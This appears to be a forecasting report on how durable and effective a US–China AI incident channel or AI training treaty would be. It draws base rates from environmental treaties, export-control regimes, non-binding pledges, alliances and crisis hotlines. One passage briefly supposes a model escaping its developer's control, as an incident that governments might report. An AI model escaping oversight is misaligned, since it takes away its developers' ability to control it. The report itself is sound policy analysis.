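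The selection also affects the second factor. Governments mostly signed limits that they could easily monitor or that required them to give up little, so the past success rate may be too high for a treaty that is hard to monitor and demands more of them. But if Washington and Beijing did sign a treaty on training, they would presumably have found a way of checking it that both could accept, which would make the past rate more relevant than it looks today. A forecaster could reasonably use that rate for a treaty with agreed inspections and a much lower one for a treaty that relied on trust.

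This class is of little use for the incident channel, because the channel limits no weapons and needs no inspectors. Secrecy could still weaken the channel. An honest report that a model had escaped its developer's control would reveal to the other government something about what the model can do and which safeguards failed. Officials might therefore answer every test call but share very little after an accident.

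## Environmental treaties, export-control arrangements and non-binding pledges

Because the incident channel limits no weapons, a forecaster may learn more about it from fields in which governments cooperate without disarming. Three such fields have long records. In environmental treaties, states restrain their own industries for a shared benefit. In export-control arrangements, the states that make a sensitive technology agree to refuse certain buyers. In non-binding pledges, governments make public promises without accepting a legal duty. Researchers have studied effectiveness most closely for environmental treaties and compliance most closely for pledges. For export controls, a forecaster has little data beyond the arrangements' start and end dates.

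### Environmental treaties

An environmental treaty typically commits each member to costly changes at home, such as cleaner factories or smaller fish catches. Every country benefits, including those that did nothing, so each government is tempted to free-ride by leaving the work to others.

The main catalogue is the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB), which contains over 3,000 agreements according to *What We Know (and Could Know) About International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020). Ronald Mitchell of the University of Oregon ran it from 2002 to 2024, and Jean-Frédéric Morin now runs it at Université Laval in Quebec (IEADB, *The IEA Database Project*).

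A forecaster can't get a survival rate by dividing the agreements still in force by 3,000. IEADB's *Definitions* explains that the list includes treaties that never took effect and treats every amendment as a separate agreement. The database also groups related documents into lineages. The lineage on pollution from ships starts with a 1954 agreement, which governments amended in 1962, 1969 and 1971 and replaced with a new convention in 1973. Anyone counting documents would count that replacement as an ending, as with the successive farm-produce agreements between the United States and Taiwan. The list also leaves out declarations and codes of conduct, so it contains nothing with the same legal form as the incident channel.

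Treaty withdrawal clauses are better documented than actual withdrawals. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) coded the clauses of 619 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. About 36 per cent specified no notice period, 34 per cent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, and about 2 per cent required more. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, general treaty law either rules it out or requires twelve months' notice.

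The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, has a lock-in period of the kind Helfer described. A member could give notice of withdrawal only after the treaty had bound it for three years, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. No member could lawfully leave within four years, so in a five-year forecast the whole risk of exit falls in the last year. A channel two governments announced in fact sheets has no such lock-in.

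Peacock and colleagues also found that states were more likely to sign agreements whose notice periods matched those they had accepted before. They suggest this is because the same officials advise on one treaty after another and come to prefer familiar wording. If so, a notice period may reflect habit as much as any judgement about how long the agreement should last, which makes it weak evidence for forecasters.

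How often states leave environmental treaties is much less clear. Morin (2019), in *Withdrawal from IEAs*, was still asking colleagues on an email list for cases beyond the well-known ones, which were Canada's exits from Kyoto and the UN convention on desertification, the US exit from the Paris Agreement and Japan's exit from the International Whaling Commission. Morin and Kim (2025), in *Too Complex to Fail*, argue that environmental cooperation absorbs withdrawals better than more centralised fields because it is so complex. Two governments linked by a single agreement lack that protection.

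### Rating whether environmental treaties work

Two research teams have used expert ratings to measure the effects of sets of international environmental rules, which political scientists call regimes. *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) split 14 regimes into components and phases to get 37 usable cases. The other team built the International Regimes Database from 23 regimes in much the same way.

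Young reports in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* that, in the 37 cases, 50 per cent of the regimes changed behaviour and 35 per cent played a significant role in solving the problem. In the larger database, the regime had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where the problem had improved.

The larger database covers 92 components of 23 regimes. Young describes it as containing 172 cases, but that figure counts expert ratings and so overstates the evidence. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) explains that two experts separately rated 80 of the components and one expert rated the other 12. Components of the same regime also tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of independent cases may be closer to 23.

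The two teams also used different standards. Young gives a formula for the more demanding one:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is the actual outcome, NR is the outcome with no regime, and CO is the best outcome the countries could have reached together. Suppose a lake would receive 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year without a treaty, 60 tonnes with it, and 20 tonnes under the best possible cooperation. Then E = (60 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.5. A treaty can therefore achieve a large cut and still score poorly if a much larger one was possible. Miles and colleagues rated regimes against both the no-regime outcome and the ideal. The larger database compares conditions at the start and end of a period and separately records how much the regime contributed.

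Breitmeier and colleagues rescaled both sets of ratings so that 0 means every case received the lowest rating and 1 means every case received the highest. Compliance averaged 0.79 in the larger database. In the data of Miles and colleagues, behavioural change averaged 0.66 and problem-solving 0.46.

These figures are average grades, which are easy to misread as percentages. *The International Regimes Database* (University of Oslo), which documents the coding, shows that compliance had four grades. A score of 0.79 could mean that 79 per cent of cases received the top grade and the rest the bottom one, or that 37 per cent received the top grade and 63 per cent the second. A forecaster therefore can't use the average to work out the probability that a member will comply.

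Three other findings bear on AI agreements:

- Making rules legally binding hardly affected compliance. The average correlation was 0.05, after controlling for other features one at a time. This makes the incident channel's informal status less of a handicap than it might seem.
- Rules that were deeper or denser went with higher compliance, with an average correlation of 0.40. This is awkward for the argument that states comply mainly with undemanding agreements, although the raters may have thought better of regimes with substantial rules.
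- Conditions mattered a great deal. Where a capable regime faced a well-understood problem with few conflicts of interest, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one, or 95 per cent. Where a weak regime faced a badly understood problem with severe conflicts, they were one to eight, or 11 per cent. With only 37 cases behind the estimates, neither extreme is precise, but the gap is very wide.

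AI training looks closer to the unfavourable conditions. Scientists disagree about the danger, and each government fears that restraint would help its rival.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Miles and colleagues rate the regimes on oil pollution from ships and on trade in endangered species as ineffective, while Young places both between success and failure. Hoffman and colleagues used statistical studies instead of expert ratings and found no measurable effect for environmental treaties. Young notes a similar split between political scientists, whose detailed case studies tend to find that regimes matter, and economists, whose calculations tend to cast doubt on this. The 50 per cent figure is therefore probably near the optimistic end.

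### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined and none has left. Members have eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and a fund helped poorer members comply.

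Compliance was imperfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were rising again. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. The treaty's effectiveness is also somewhat disputed, since Young mentions evidence that countries reduced these chemicals voluntarily.

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and in 2011 Canada became the first member to give notice of withdrawal. In a 2016 study, Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found that all 36 countries that took part to the end met their targets, nine of them by using credits for cuts made elsewhere. Many former communist countries met theirs easily because their industries had shrunk after 1990. Governments agreed a second round of targets for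 2013 to 2020, but these took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Kyoto is still formally in force, although its emissions targets have expired. It would score perfectly on formal survival and very well on compliance among the countries that stayed. But global emissions kept rising throughout, because the targets did not cover the countries where emissions were growing fastest. Montreal would score well on all three outcomes. The two treaties belong to the same reference class and roughly the same decade, and the biggest difference between them is probably cost. Refrigerator makers could switch chemicals far more easily than economies could stop burning fossil fuels.

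The US record on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty that largely superseded Kyoto, shows that the date a forecaster checks can determine whether they count a withdrawal. Paris took effect in November 2016. The United States left under President Trump on 4 November 2020, rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021, and left again under Trump on 27 January 2026. A researcher who checked US membership in November 2021, five years after the treaty took effect, might have recorded no exit, while one who checked a year earlier would have recorded a failure.

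American presidents can change the country's international commitments alone. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979 without Congress's explicit approval, according to the legal website Lawfare, and the Supreme Court dismissed a senator's challenge without settling the constitutional question. Since 2001 the White House has changed party five times, and four of those changes brought a formal reversal of the US position on Kyoto or Paris. All of the presidents in that period stayed in the Montreal Protocol.

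This suggests that the change of president in January 2029 threatens the incident channel mainly if the channel becomes a partisan issue. Its low cost makes it more like the Montreal Protocol, but it is part of a relationship that American politicians argue about constantly.

Environmental treaties resemble the hypothetical training treaty in that each country would accept restraint to make everyone safer. But a country that stopped training its most capable models might fear that a rival would keep training and come to dominate it, a fear that countries cutting their emissions don't usually have about rivals that keep emitting. The environmental rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a training treaty.

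### Export-control arrangements

In an export-control arrangement, supplier countries agree on a list of sensitive goods and on rules for selling them. Members lose some sales, and each is tempted to supply a customer that the others have refused. Most arrangements are informal, with members adopting the common list in their own laws and making their own licensing decisions.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in 1950 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members were the United States, most of its European allies, Japan and, later, Australia. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter controls that applied to China, and other members soon followed. CoCom continued even though its members sometimes disagreed over policy.

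CoCom's best-known violation involved the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned arms maker Kongsberg. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers, and Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The exporters falsely described the machines in their licence applications. CoCom did not detect the sale, but an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it in 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted the companies' denials.

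The case became a public scandal in 1987, when American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Congress later imposed sanctions on both companies. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. Sceptics pointed out that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. CoCom survived the scandal, and its members tightened enforcement.

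Members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994 because the Cold War was over. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, replaced it in July 1996, more than two years later. Its members exchange information about sales and refusals, but none can veto another's export. Russia, the main successor to the Soviet Union, which CoCom had been built to exclude, was a founding member and had a say over the list of controlled goods.

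Three other arrangements complete the class:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 after India tested a nuclear device, covers nuclear materials and equipment.
- The Australia Group, founded in 1985, covers goods that could help to make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, covers missiles, large drones and their components.

These five histories allow a rough estimate of formal survival. CoCom lasted 44 years. The other four still existed at the end of 2025, after roughly 50, 40, 38 and 29 years. The total is about 200 arrangement-years with one ending, or a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year. Five-year survival is therefore exp(−5 × 0.005), about 98 per cent. A standard interval for a single observed event runs from 87 to almost 100 per cent. The list probably leaves out short-lived arrangements that few people remember,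 which would make the survival estimate too high.

No comparable rate exists for compliance. Governments treat much of the information they exchange as confidential, and each interprets the shared rules for itself. China has supplied Pakistan with reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement allowed it, while other governments objected that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules forbade the sales. A researcher who accepted China's explanation would record no violation.

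### Surviving without functioning

Members seldom have much reason to end an export-control arrangement. A state that left would gain little freedom, since it already decides on its own licences, and would lose its seat and some information. Consensus rules give an unhappy member another reason to stay, because it can block whatever it dislikes.

Requiring consensus slows a large group. As a simplified example, suppose each of Wassenaar's 42 members independently objects to one proposal in fifty. The chance that nobody objects to a given proposal is then 0.98⁴², or about 43 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for a group of two. In practice objections are not independent, because a single member with a general grievance can block proposal after proposal.

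Russia has been in that position since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that it has blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists. Wassenaar's members have made mostly minor changes to the lists since the invasion, and several governments have acted outside the arrangement. In 2024 the United States and several allies introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's control list with items that Wassenaar's members had been unable to adopt by consensus, and the change took effect that November.

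The other two main regimes were in a similar state in 2025. China had resisted India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. The Missile Technology Control Regime strongly discourages sales of large drones, but in September 2025 the United States said it would review them as it does sales of crewed aircraft. It thus loosened a shared rule by reinterpreting it, without leaving the regime or persuading the other members.

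These regimes look excellent when judged by formal survival, but Wassenaar's ability to update its list for new technologies looks much weaker. This is a serious concern for a treaty on AI training, which would need to revise its technical limits often. If every revision required consensus, one government could make the treaty obsolete by blocking updates, even while it remained in force.

The warning also applies in part to the incident channel, which could remain open for years while the two sides fail to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, export-control arrangements are a poor reference class for the channel, because they mostly unite suppliers against outsiders, whereas the channel connects two rivals. They would be a better guide to an agreement among the countries that make advanced AI chips.

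### Non-binding pledges and their scores

Governments make non-binding pledges when they want to commit themselves publicly but do not want a treaty or cannot get one approved. A government that breaks such a pledge faces embarrassment and possibly retaliation, but no legal claim.

The most systematic compliance records concern the summits of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and the broader G20. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects commitments from each summit's documents and checks what members did before the next summit, usually about a year later. Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

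percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The long-run average is roughly 75 per cent for the G7. A companion group's average for the G20 is about 71 per cent.

These percentages can overstate how often governments fully kept their pledges, because partial compliance earns half marks. If f is the share of scores for full compliance and p the share for partial compliance, the average is f + p/2. An average of 75 per cent could mean that members fully complied three-quarters of the time and did nothing in the remaining quarter, or that they fully complied half the time and partly complied the other half. The share of full compliance therefore lies between 50 and 75 per cent for the G7 and between 42 and 71 per cent for the G20.

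Under this system, the incident channel might earn half a mark in its first year if officials had met but not opened a line. That half mark would go into an average that readers might take as the share of promises kept. If the line had still not opened by 2031, the channel would count as a "no" on the forecast question.

Critics raise other objections. The researchers choose which commitments to assess, and governments may put more effort into prominent ones than into obscure ones in an annex. A vague promise to support innovation can earn the same score as a demanding one. A member also receives credit for doing what it had already planned, so the score measures compliance but is a poor measure of effectiveness. If the first objection is right, the averages are too high for pledges in general, but this matters less for the incident channel because two presidents announced it themselves.

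An earlier study by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels gave a much lower figure than Toronto's. It scored fulfilment of economic undertakings from the summits of 1975 to 1989 at only about 0.31, where 1 meant complete fulfilment. The study looked at measurable economic goals, such as growth and inflation, which governments influence but do not control, so the gap does not necessarily show that governments became more reliable. Toronto's subject matter is closer to the channel, because governments can open a line if they want to.

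### Three nuclear promises

The nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016 produced unusually concrete pledges. President Obama invited about fifty governments to Washington in 2010 to discuss keeping nuclear material from terrorists, and many brought their own promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised to give up its highly enriched uranium and had shipped out the last of it by March 2012. In a report that month, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American non-governmental organisations, estimated that governments had completed about 80 per cent of their 2010 national commitments.

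That is one of the better records for non-binding pledges, but governments chose their own promises, and some probably promised things they were about to do anyway. They also knew they would report to another summit in two years. The series ended in 2016, after Russia declined to attend the last meeting. Scheduled reviews by the presidents would be a reason to expect better compliance with the incident channel, provided the reviews continued.

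The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 show that rivals can make large weapons withdrawals without a treaty. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and overseas bases. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. By the middle of that year both sides had withdrawn thousands of weapons. A treaty would have taken much longer, and the Soviet Union would have dissolved before anyone could ratify it.

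Neither side accepted inspections. American officials have complained since the early 2000s that Russia has not kept all its promises, and nobody outside the Russian government can check its remaining stock. In 2023 Russia said it had sent short-range nuclear warheads to Belarus, from which the Soviet-era ones had been withdrawn under the initiatives. No document records when the initiatives ended, if they have. A forecaster could cite the withdrawals to defend scoring the initiatives a success at five years, but the later years are much harder to score.

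In the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The US State Department described the deal as political commitments, not a treaty. The UN Security Council endorsed it and created a procedure, known as snapback, that let a participant restore earlier UN sanctions without facing a veto.

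President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept complying, as international inspectors verified, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions increased. Iran passed the agreed limits on enriched uranium in 2019 and was far beyond them by 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move legally invalid.

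The Iran nuclear deal still formally existed on its fifth anniversary in July 2020, but it had failed on compliance, because the United States had left and Iran was exceeding the limits. It may nevertheless have been effective for about three years, since Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled many centrifuges. A forecast that all the original parties would still be taking part after five years would have been wrong.

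Of the three classes, non-binding pledges probably match the incident channel best in legal form. Like the 2015 US–China pledge on cyber theft, the channel rests on leaders' stated intentions, and a later president could abandon it without anyone's approval. Declarations from AI summits have the same form, but most are too vague and too recent to supply a useful rate. The G7 scores are less suitable in other ways because they cover mostly friendly governments over about a year. Assuming the same rate would hold between Washington and Beijing for five years would be a large and probably optimistic extrapolation.

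The table gives the best general figure for each outcome. A blank means no sound figure exists. The entries use different periods and scales, so they are not interchangeable.

| Class | Formal survival | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental treaties | | Average rating of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Breitmeier and colleagues) | 50% of rated cases changed behaviour and 35% played a significant role in solving the problem (Young) |
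| Export-control arrangements | About 98% over five years, with a plausible range of 87% to almost 100% | | |
| Non-binding pledges | | G7 about 75% and G20 about 71% over roughly a year, with half marks for partial compliance | |

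## Bilateral deals between rival powers and broad multilateral treaties

The Wassenaar Arrangement would continue if Russia left, but the incident channel has only two members and ends if either leaves. Forecasters who use an exit rate from large treaties therefore have to consider how a single exit would affect the agreement.

### One exit among two members or a hundred

Suppose each member of an agreement has the same chance, h, of leaving in any year, and that members decide independently. An agreement with n members gets through ten years without an exit only if every member stays every year, so

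P(at least one exit in ten years) = 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰ⁿ

The table sets h at 0.2 per cent, the middle of the range from Helfer's count of treaty exits, and at 2 per cent, which might suit members who trust each other less.

| Agreement | Yearly exit rate per member | At least one exit in ten years | Agreement ends in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | 0.2% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 members, ends if more than half leave | 0.2% | 86% | practically 0% |
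| 100 members, ends if either of two key members leaves | 0.2% | 86% | 4% |
| Two members | 2% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 members, ends if more than half leave | 2% | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 100 members, ends if either of two key members leaves | 2% | practically 100% | 33% |

A large treaty is far more likely than a two-party deal to lose a member but far less likely to end, unless it depends on particular members. A treaty on AI training would depend on the United States and China, so even with a hundred members it would be as fragile as a deal between those two alone.

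Assuming that members leave independently makes large treaties look safer than they are. At the lower rate, the chance that ten or more of the hundred members leave within ten years is only about 3 in 100,000. Since most of the unilateral exits in Schmidt's data followed an earlier exit from the same treaty, the real chance is probably much higher.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and left in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. By the end of 2025 no other state had withdrawn, including Japan and South Korea, which had the most obvious reason to. About 190 members remained, and they have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

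The same dispute ended the Agreed Framework of 1994, a two-party deal in which North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the fuel shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the international inspectors. The NPT survived the dispute with one fewer member.

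The NPT has had one exit in more than 8,000 member-years, a rate of about 0.01 per cent a year, which is far below Helfer's range. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the count excludes the states most likely to leave. And Iraq and Libya stayed in the treaty while running secret weapons programmes.

### What ends two-party commitments

Military alliances provide the best data on how two-party commitments end. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) tracks 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, following each until it ended or until the end of 2001, and records when and how they ended.

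| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side violated or renounced it | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
| Both sides replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
| It reached its planned end | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
| Still running, or replaced on the same terms | 44 | 15% | |

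Alliances that ended in violation had lasted longer on average than those that ended as planned. A short duration is therefore weak evidence that an agreement was violated, which supports what Koremenos said about American agreements.

Leeds and Savun used competing-risks analysis, which treats each kind of ending as a separate risk that an alliance faces every year and estimates which conditions raise or lower each risk. When an alliance ends in one way, the analysis treats it as censored from that date when estimating the risk of every other kind of ending.

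Dividing the 105 violations by the 3,878 alliance-years covered by the models gives a rough hazard rate of 2.7 per cent a year, so about 87 per cent of alliances would get through five years without a violation. Adding the replacements raises the hazard to 4.6 per cent and lowers five-year survival to 79 per cent. Counting every kind of ending lowers it further, to 72 per cent. These hazards are slightly too high, because the models left out 15 of the 304 alliances for lack of data.

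The danger of an early ending, by violation or replacement, rose when circumstances had changed since the signing:

- It was 88 per cent higher once either ally's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth.
- It was 62 per cent higher once either ally faced a much weaker outside threat, although this result depends on how one defines "much weaker".
- It was 53 per cent higher after a change in either ally's political institutions. A new president from another party would not count.
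- It was 226 per cent higher in a year when either ally joined another alliance. Leeds and Savun think this figure misleading, because some governments look for a new partner when they already want to leave the old one.

The hazard of violation in particular was 59 per cent lower in alliances between a major and a minor power than in alliances between equals, and 62 per cent lower when the agreement also covered non-military cooperation, such as trade. Alliances that legislatures had ratified were no less likely to end in violation than those made by an exchange of notes. This suggests that the incident channel's informal status matters less than the fact that it joins two major powers whose relative strength is changing.

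Leeds and Savun accept that governments choose these features, so friendship between allies may explain both why they cooperate on trade and why they keep their promises. Their rates also describe friends, because they left out pacts in which rivals merely promised not to attack each other. Their coding assumed that an alliance was still in force if nobody mentioned it. The alliance data therefore measure formal endings between partners, whereas the forecast is about whether two rivals will answer each other's messages.

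### Moscow and Washington

A closer reference class is arrangements between rivals to communicate about accidents and crises. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, messages between the U.S. and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August using teleprinters. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates the link's first use to the 1967 Six-Day War and lists the agreement as still in force in January 2020. In November 2024 a Kremlin spokesman said that a secure line between the presidents existed but was not in use.

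The Incidents at Sea agreement followed two serious collisions between American and Soviet warships, in 1970 and 1971. Naval staff negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, and the governments signed it in May 1972. It requires ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance and not to simulate attacks on each other. Each navy can complain through the other's naval attaché, and the two meet every year to review incidents.

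The agreement soon had to survive bad relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated Soviet violations around the USS *Harlan County*, a ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser changed the outcome by arguing that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish dinners.

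In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American fleet commander as saying that the harassment stopped after a protest under the agreement. His account gives only one side, but it is unusual evidence that the agreement worked, because it links a particular complaint to a change in behaviour.

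The U.S. Naval Institute mentions breaks of several years between reviews. The two navies met in 2016, although they had stopped communicating regularly after Russia annexed Crimea (Stars and Stripes, 2016). They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. Winkler wrote in May 2022 that the war could justify withdrawing from such accords, but that they existed for exactly such times.

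In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock, to exchange notices about missiles. In 2013 they created a working group on cyber security and decided to use the centres' link to exchange information about incidents. According to Russia Matters, the group was suspended in the wake of the Ukraine crisis, while the agreement on the centres remained in force. The September 2026 texts promise both a dialogue on AI and a channel, and this precedent suggests that the dialogue is more likely to stop than the channel.

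### Beijing and Washington

China and the United States agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft in a NATO operation mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two countries' defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

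The two defence ministries had also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998. It provides for regular meetings about encounters between their ships and aircraft, but unlike the Incidents at Sea agreement, it began as a forum for talks, without detailed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) describes how crises in 1999, 2001 and 2009 harmed military contacts in general.

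Meetings under the US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement have stopped and restarted since 2020. Chinese officers did not appear for a video session on 14–16 December 2020, as The Diplomat's *PLA No-Shows US-China Maritime Safety Talks* (2020) reported. China said the Americans had tried to force the agenda, according to South China Morning Post's *US and China maritime defence talks to resume* (2021). The two sides met in December 2021, but China suspended the talks in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The two sides have met regularly since, most recently in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, when they also discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

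The United States has also suspended military exchanges with China, after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and resumed them in 1993.

UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says China also suspended a hotline in August 2022. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but used it little. In October 2025 their defence ministers agreed to set up military channels. In September 2026 the two militaries promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treating each of these three promises as a new channel would mean counting much the same channel three times.

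The memorandum is the closest comparison for the AI incident channel, since both came out of the same summit. A working group met on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes this as the group's fourth meeting, while UA.News calls it the first, apparently meaning the first since the summit. The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian digest of the Hong Kong paper's reporting. Forecasters should therefore allow for the possibility that the AI channel never opens.

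### Counting the narrow class

Suppose the rule is to include every standing channel or regular forum for accidents and crises that the United States set up by agreement with Moscow or Beijing and that began operating. The table scores the seven described above on their fifth anniversaries. "Probably" means that contacts were fairly normal that year, but there is little public evidence about the channel itself.

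| Channel | Agreed | Formally in being at five years | Working at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 1963 | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | 1972 | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| US–China presidential hotline | 1998 | Yes | Probably |
| US–China maritime talks | 1998 | Yes | Probably |
| US–China defence telephone link | 2008 | Yes | Probably |
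| US–Russian cyber working group | 2013 | Suspended | No |

On this count, six of the seven channels (86 per cent) were working after five years, with a plausible range of 49 to 97 per cent by Wilson's method. The six include all three Chinese channels, although the presidential hotline had failed in its second year and the maritime talks were suspended in their twenty-fifth. The Chinese channels' five-year anniversaries fell in 2003 and 2013, when relations were fairly calm.

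Counting months keeps the estimate from depending on whether the talks were suspended on an anniversary date. From January 2020 to November 2026 the maritime talks were suspended for about 20 of 83 months, or 24 per cent. If relations over the next five years resemble those years, a US–China channel that had opened would have about a three-in-four chance of operating on a given date. That is probably a better starting point for the incident channel than 86 per cent, since the question is about one particular day. It may still be too high for crises, when the channel would matter most, because Chinese leaders and officials were hardest to reach then.

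None of these rates measures effectiveness. *Call me, maybe?*, an investigation of hotlines by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work and that their effectiveness is very uncertain.

### What China and the United States have promised on substance

Agreements that asked the two governments to change their conduct have a worse record on compliance. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial gain. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks and set up a hotline for urgent cybercrime cases. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By late 2018, American officials were publicly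 accusing China of breaking the pledge, which China denied. Neither government renounced it, but the talks lapsed after 2017.

The Phase One trade agreement of January 2020 is easier to score because it set numerical targets. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 level, for a total of about $502 billion. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counted purchases of about $289 billion, or 57 per cent of the total. Two years at the 2017 level would have come to $302 billion, so China bought none of the promised extra $200 billion. It reached 83 per cent of the target for farm goods but only 37 per cent for energy. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, especially in travel, but the targets would have been very ambitious in any year.

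In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It is too recent to score at the five-year mark, and outsiders cannot check what either military's software does. The November 2026 understanding seems to go further, because Bessent applied it to any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

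The trade truce between the two countries has continued through short extensions. The September summit extended it by two months, according to ABC News, and the next deadline is in January 2027. Like the farm-produce deals with Taiwan, it could appear in a dataset as several brief agreements.

Only two of the agreements, the cyber pledge and Phase One, are old enough to judge at five years. Both still formally existed at that point, but according to American evidence China had kept neither. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the other US–China evidence that arrangements rarely end and often stop working. They are a poor guide to whether officials will answer a message, but they give more reason to worry about whether a duty to report AI accidents honestly or a limit on training would be kept.

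### Do only superpower deals count?

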